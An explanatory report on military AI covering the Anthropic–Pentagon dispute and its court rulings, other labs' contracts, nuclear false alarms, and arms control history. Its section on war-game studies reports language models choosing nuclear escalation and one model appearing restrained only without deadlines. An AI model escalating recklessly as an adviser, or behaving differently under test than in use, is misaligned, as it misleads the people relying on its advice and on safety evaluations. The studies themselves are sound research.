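### Anthropic's two exceptions

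The US government has used Claude on classified networks since June 2024, and until February 2026 it was the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

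That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Neither prohibition covered decision support, so an officer who spent only 20 seconds reviewing each target Claude recommended before approving it would probably have complied with Anthropic's terms.

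Relations worsened in January 2026. US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. That month, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts.

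On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

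The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

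### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had invoked two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. They have gone in opposite directions.

The California case concerned a law meant to guard against the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

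The second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a broader 2018 law. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

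The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they covered different models. Lin considered a model Anthropic had already delivered, to which it could do almost nothing, while the appeals court also considered the next model, which Anthropic could still change a great deal. But the appeals court's ruling makes it legally risky for suppliers to train models to refuse requests, and such refusals are the limits most likely to work on a network the supplier cannot see. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

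On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands, although Lin set aside the other one. The exclusion has not been complete in practice. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

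### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*), but it has not published the contracts. In July Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for their full text and whether all eight companies had the same terms. Public knowledge of the contracts comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and from press reports. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes reported wording from Google's contract, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) covers xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

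| | Basic permission | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Military uses within its usage policy | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Must not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Cloud-only access, its own safety software, cleared staff |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No veto, and must help adjust safety settings on request |
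| xAI | All lawful use | None made public | None made public |

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects its limits better than Anthropic's did, and it has a good case on enforcement. Its models run in a cloud where it operates its own safety software, so it has some chance of noticing a breach. But its limit on directing autonomous weapons is weak, because it applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. If an autonomous weapon passed the senior reviews, this clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

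OpenAI also relies on its models not running on the weapons themselves. This would stop them from choosing targets for a drone after jamming cuts its link, but it would not physically prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for drones that are still connected.

The company says its contract refers to current law and policy, so a later change could not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. The wording gives their view some support, because it cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for its testing requirements but mentions only an undated "Department policy" in the clause on human control. The pending revision of the directive makes the question more pressing.

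Google's reported wording is broader in that it explicitly includes target selection. But "should not be used for" is weaker than a prohibition, and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). None of the published terms sets a minimum time for human review. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds, which would stop the most mechanical approvals but is hardly enough time to check a target.

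### Who should decide

Hegseth argued against Anthropic that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. Planning would also be harder if eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, because a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

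Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to the military. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, says the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations. On autonomous weapons, its position resembles that of an engine maker that refuses to certify an engine for temperatures at which it has failed. The maker knows the product's faults, and the buyer can go elsewhere. This argument should no longer apply if realistic tests show that the models have become reliable enough. The Pentagon's operational testing office could help determine whether they have, if it keeps enough of its budget.

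The surveillance exception depends more on a judgment about rights, where the company's technical knowledge gives it less authority. Yet the democratic argument does not clearly favour the Pentagon either, because Hegseth imposed "any lawful use" by memorandum and the department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. The argument better supports having Congress set the limits, as several bills prompted by the dispute proposed. Until Congress does so, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on military AI from outside the government.

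### Whether competition wears the limits down

The Pentagon needs only one willing supplier for each task, so a limit holds only if every capable company insists on it. Suppose each company has a 70% chance of insisting, independently of the others. The chance that the limit holds is then 70% with one company, 24% (0.7⁴) with four, and about 6% with eight. Although most companies in this example would insist on the limit, a large enough market would almost certainly include one that would not.

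AI companies influence one another, and in 2026 this mostly helped the Pentagon. An official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other laboratories (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Anthropic had some leverage at first. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who said that competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses and that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult. But the Pentagon announced its eight agreements less than ten weeks after Hegseth's ultimatum. Signing a contract is quicker than moving classified work to a new model, and the Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, so Anthropic's refusal did cause difficulty, which the Pentagon chose to accept.

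A limit would last longer if the leading companies all insisted on it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. But OpenAI had reached its own agreement on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Even a limit shared by all of them would have less effect on drones, because the recognition software that steers drones can be small and cheap, and many firms can build it.

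Public attention may protect some limits better than others. On 2 March, days after signing, OpenAI announced new contract wording that explicitly prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, but it announced no change to the clause on autonomous weapons.

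## What nuclear history shows about keeping people in the decision

The directives and contracts that limit military AI are only a few years old, and few have faced a serious test. Nuclear forces have a much longer record. Since the 1950s, governments have used computers to detect attacks, and locks, codes and standing orders to control who may respond. On several occasions, officers had only minutes to decide whether a machine's warning of a nuclear attack was real.

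### The always/never problem

A nuclear-armed government wants its weapons to work whenever its leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Suppose a general cannot fire a missile without a code from the president. This stops a general who wants to start a war, but it also stops a loyal one from retaliating if an attack has killed everyone who knew the code. If the general keeps a copy, he can retaliate after such an attack, but he can also start a war.

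Permissive action links, coded locks on the weapons themselves, favour "never" by preventing unauthorised use. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop a pilot from leaving with one. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code held by higher command, and later models disable themselves after several wrong attempts.

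Services that cared more about weapons always working when ordered resisted coded locks. The US Navy left them off its submarine missiles for decades because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. It instead required several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the lock provided little real control, much like an approval that an officer gives without checking what is being approved.

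Advance delegation of launch authority favours "always". Declassified documents show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president. In Britain, each new prime minister instead writes letters, kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine, that tell the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Delegation keeps a person in the decision but moves the decision to someone else or to an earlier time. A prime minister can take days over the letters but cannot know what war they will apply to. An officer who lets a gun fire automatically for a whole shift also gains time to decide but knows less about the circumstances, though the stakes are far lower.

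### Launch under attack and Perimeter

Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so a government may plan to fire them before an enemy's warheads arrive, which is called launch under attack. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach a silo in the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that or less. Staff need part of that time to confirm the warning, brief the president and send the order, so by common estimates the president has ten minutes at most to decide. The option makes retaliation more certain, but nobody can recall a missile fired in response to a false alarm. Missiles on submarines at sea are much harder to destroy, so a government that relies on them can wait to see whether anything explodes.

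Soviet leaders feared that a strike on Moscow would kill them before they could respond at all. Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system. On this account it works in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
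3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to fire, special rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore decide at the beginning and at the end, and the machine determines when authority changes hands. Yarynich said that the military considered and rejected a fully automatic version. But other Soviet officials, interviewed by American researchers after the Cold War, described a version in which the sensors alone could trigger the launch, though they disagreed about whether it was ever built. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but how automatic it is today is not public.

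Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain would not have to launch on an unconfirmed warning. This is a good argument, and automation can sometimes give a person more time. But the argument depends on the officers in the bunker, who would have almost no information and would know that the system had already indicated an attack on their country. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes using AI for automated retaliation as highly risky and recommends against it.

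### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile force. Officers held an emergency conference. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD checked directly with the satellites and radars, none of which had detected a missile, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live system. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

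On 3 June 1980, screens showed two missiles, then a much larger number, then none, and different headquarters saw different figures. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Once again, the satellites and radars showed no missiles. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused the alarm. The warning network constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

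Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 220 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to telephone the president when he learned from a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

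The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in a bunker near Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as high. Petrov had to tell his superiors what it meant. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that engineers had rushed the system into service, and the staff who watched the satellite images could not see any launch. He reported a malfunction, although he later put his confidence at no better than fifty-fifty. It was too early for ground radars to detect any missiles, so he had to wait several minutes before the lack of radar detections confirmed his judgment. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

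Popular accounts may overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. His superiors would also have looked for confirmation from radar, and the decision to retaliate was not his. But a report of a real attack would have put them under time pressure to decide. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders took the danger of an American attack seriously.

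In all three cases, people had a source of information that did not share the computer's fault and enough time to check it. Petrov also had a reason to doubt the warning system, and he might have been slower to doubt one with a better record. A program could apply some of his reasoning, for example by flagging an attack of only five missiles as implausible, but someone would have to think of that rule in advance.

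### What an alarm is worth

Simple arithmetic also favours doubt. Suppose a warning system checks the sky at regular intervals, and one check in 100,000 coincides with a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is none. It sounds very reliable. But in 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack in 99 cases out of about 10,100, or 1% of the time. In the notation of probability theory:

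P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate because no such attack has ever happened. But changing the figures one at a time shows what would make an alarm more believable.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One system, as above | 1% |
| One system with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
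| One system in a crisis, when one check in 1,000 coincides with an attack | 50% |
| Two equally good systems with unrelated errors, both giving an alarm | 91% |
| The same two systems, if the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 9% |

A second system with unrelated errors helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. AI is attractive partly because it can combine satellite, radar and other data into a single assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that this could give decision-makers more time, which would be a benefit. But if one model interprets all the data, one mistake in the model can make every source seem to agree. In 1979, NORAD's officers could check what the radar stations had detected. Their successors would need to keep that ability and practise using it.

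Officers have more reason to believe an alarm when war is likely, so dismissing every warning would also be a mistake. But during a crisis, forces move in unusual ways and tired people misread their screens, so false alarms may become more common just as officers become more willing to believe them.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scholars disagree about whether good organisation can keep such errors from ever causing a disaster. One school, based largely on research at Berkeley into aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, duplicate important equipment, let the people nearest a problem act on it, and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however careful the staff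 are, if the parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee and one failure leads quickly to the next.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had thought the record would support the optimists, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found many more close calls than he expected, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. Some of them came from safety measures. The United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear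 explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked to commanders exactly like an attack.

Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that none of these incidents led to war, and that the Air Force stopped routinely flying armed bombers on alert after Thule. Organisations did learn from accidents, but the lessons tended to prevent only a repeat of the same failure. The faulty chip set off an alarm just seven months after the test data had, because of an unrelated fault in the same warning network.

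Adding AI would make the system more complex and, if it speeds up decisions, leave less time to contain a failure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation captures how the whole nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis. If so, engineers cannot test AI in the conditions where a mistake would matter most. AI could also remove some old causes of accidents. For example, a program that compared the 1980 messages with the radar data might have identified the fault in seconds. Sagan's evidence does not rule out that benefit, but it is a reason to ask what new accident such a program might cause.

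### What the absence of nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record is too short to show that the safeguards work. If the chance of nuclear use were 1% a year, the probability of going 81 years without it would be 44%. At 3% a year, it would be about 8%. The record is good evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but it does not distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

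The historical record is also a biased sample, because historians can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war, and a nuclear war might have left few historians. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of simulated crises, gives this "survivorship bias" as a reason to suspect that the taboo against nuclear use is more fragile than it seems. The false alarms are similarly limited as evidence about human judgement. Petrov was right to disbelieve his computer, but no officer has ever faced a true warning, so nobody knows how often human scepticism would lead officers to dismiss a real attack. No state is known to have let a machine make the launch decision, so we cannot compare the human record with a machine's.

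The historical record includes particular faults that would have been more dangerous if the computer's output had led straight to a launch. That is a strong enough reason to keep a person between the two, even though the record cannot prove that people are safer than machines.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Since there have been no nuclear wars to study, researchers have turned to simulations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was the base version of GPT-4, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions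 and avoid harm. All of these models are now long out of date.

Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of nuclear superpowers, with six games between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

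At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, according to the main text, the accident rule pushed a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 up to the maximum. (Some of the footnotes describe these as choices by GPT-5.2.)

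When the scenario had no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. It used them in every game that had a deadline and won 75% of the time, so a safety test without time pressure would have made it look restrained.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often AI would recommend nuclear war in reality. Every game had a winner, and the scenarios gave the models reasons not to back down, such as a warning that the opportunity might not return. The accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could only make the situation worse. No people played, so it is unclear whether they would have been more cautious under the same rules. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes it hard to isolate their effect.

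A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less nuclear escalation than Payne did. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had to recommend doing nothing, threatening force or using force, with conventional and nuclear options for each. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The model that most often recommended actual nuclear use did so in 1.9% of its answers. Much of the difference from Payne's results probably comes from the study design, because a crisis cannot build up over twenty turns in a single multiple-choice question.

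The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A staff officer who asked such a model once, in a crisis, would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might have produced a different one.

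AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects to studies such as Payne's on the grounds that no government intends to let a language model decide. It argues that the real danger lies in arms races, miscalculation and machine speed, which make people more likely to choose war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to hand over the decision. The experiments are best understood as evidence about language models as advisers, and they give good reason for caution about using them in that role.

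### Promises of human control

Governments have promised more about AI and nuclear weapons than about any other military use of AI. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the wording of the main statements, which vary in scope.

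| Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| United States, report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
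| Russia, report to the same conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The joint statement by President Biden and President Xi matters because the two countries are rivals and agree on little else in this area. But it is narrower than the Western statement of 2022, since it doesn't cover the information a leader uses to decide. The broader American promise has become less secure. The US State Department included it in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI but removed it from the published version. The 2024 rule that bound US agencies to it appears to have lapsed in June 2026, although the report to the treaty conference had repeated the commitment.

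The UN General Assembly tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. Its resolution of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will do so. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

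The United States, Britain and France opposed a text whose preamble cited their own promises. Their reasons are not entirely clear. They may have objected to the demand for published policies, or to other states setting the terms. Klare quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime", but that warning concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in any case. Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. In November 2026 Mexico's foreign minister promoted an initiative to keep AI from making decisions about weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). In December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of such weapons, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico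 Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The latest promise is also the vaguest. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that "SI" makes (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

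*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent at greater length, adding that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The two halves of that sentence describe different agreements. If people must be involved in every military decision, neither country could keep using ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. If the rule covers only major actions, it would presumably apply to a nuclear strike but might not to a drone that picks its own target.

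Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that phrase covers AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is still the clearer commitment, because both governments put it in writing and it specifies which decision it covers.

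### What a launch pledge leaves open

In a nuclear decision, sensors collect data, staff judge whether there is an attack, planners prepare options, the leader chooses, and officers transmit the order. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use covers only the leader's choice. Suppose one model identifies an attack in satellite data with 97% confidence, another ranks three responses, and the president has six minutes to pick one. The president still decides, as promised, but software has determined what the president believes is happening and which responses seem possible. War on the Rocks similarly argues that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

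AI is already used in some of this work. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US nuclear forces telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. The command has other duties, so this does not show that AI assesses missile warnings. Among the major pledges, only the 2022 wording, which refers to "informing" decisions, clearly covers such uses. It requires human involvement but does not specify how much, so an officer who passes on a model's assessment without reading it would still meet the requirement.

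Countries may also have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command bunker. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and that independent auditors examine those tools. Nuclear-armed states guard these systems more closely than almost anything else, so they are unlikely to admit foreign auditors. Domestic auditors with the right clearances are more realistic.

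Kimball suggests several measures that a state could adopt without waiting for its rivals. It could keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems, ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and give up plans for rapid retaliation. The last measure would help most with the problem that the false alarms revealed, because a leader with hours to spare can have people check a model's assessment against the original data. However, missiles in silos might not survive the wait, so the state would have to depend on its submarines and mobile launchers. AI may weaken that option too. Kimball warns that it could help countries find and track each other's nuclear forces. A government that no longer trusted its submarines to stay hidden would again be under pressure to launch quickly, with a human still formally making the decision.

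## What past arms control suggests about limits on military AI

States have tried to limit weapons for centuries, with uneven results. During the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities and sank merchant ships without warning, despite rules against both, yet neither used poison gas on the other. Arms control covers any agreement, written or tacit, by which states restrict the development, production or use of a weapon. Its record gives some idea of which limits on military AI might last.

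### What makes a limit hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked for patterns in cases ranging from medieval crossbows to nuclear missiles. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09.

In their account, states want to limit a weapon if its military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which may mean cruel injuries, harm to civilians or a threat to stability. Military value matters most. Pope Innocent II forbade using crossbows against Christians in 1139, but European armies used them widely by the end of the century because a commoner with little training could kill an armoured knight with one.

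States must also be able to keep the limit they want. The limit needs a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids, and armies must be able to obey it in combat. Each state needs some way to tell whether the others comply, and agreement is easier if only a few states have to consent. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference.

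These conditions partly reflect hindsight. Someone who knows that the crossbow ban failed is likely to rate the crossbow as a valuable weapon. Horror is also hard to measure, and the study acknowledges that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him. The conditions are therefore more useful for comparing proposals than for predicting whether a particular one will succeed.

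Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws lessons from nuclear weapons alone: norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions uphold them, and organised groups of experts can get arms control started. But Maas also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to Perrow's "normal accidents", and therefore considers assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate. If Maas is right, states could all obey a treaty requiring such control and still suffer the accidents it was meant to prevent.

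### Blinding lasers and poison gas

In 1995 the members of the CCW, the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Many armies could build such weapons and the ban has no inspectors, but no army is known to have fielded one. This is the best precedent for banning a weapon before anyone uses it, but it was an easy case because states gave up little. Lasers that dazzle a soldier temporarily remain legal and have much the same military use. Better lasers have not made the ban obsolete, because it depends on a weapon's purpose and not on its power or wavelength.

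Poison gas was harder to control. In 1899, states meeting in The Hague banned projectiles that spread it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied lines. Germany argued that canisters were not projectiles. Britain responded with gas a few months later, and before long both sides were firing it in shells.

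The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned any use of gas in war, although many states reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and made no significant use of it in combat. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. States also gave up little military advantage by not using gas. It had caused less than 1% of the deaths in the First World War, and commanders expected it to provoke retaliation without winning battles. Restraint was weaker where the victim could not retaliate, and Japan used gas against China, which had none.

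The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections. States have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). By 2022, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles. But the Syrian government used gas before and after it joined the treaty, often against civilians who had no protection and could not respond in kind. Members can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

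### The secret Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was building a new generation of biological weapons as it signed, and the programme continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not disprove this. Those governments learned the scale of the programme only after Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989.

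Biological weapons work was easy to conceal because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Inspectors might have missed a good deal, but Soviet officials never had to risk an inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose American secrets. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) warns that limits on military AI could fail in the same way, since military AI also runs on civilian equipment and the leading powers resist binding rules.

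### Why the rules on submarines and bombing failed

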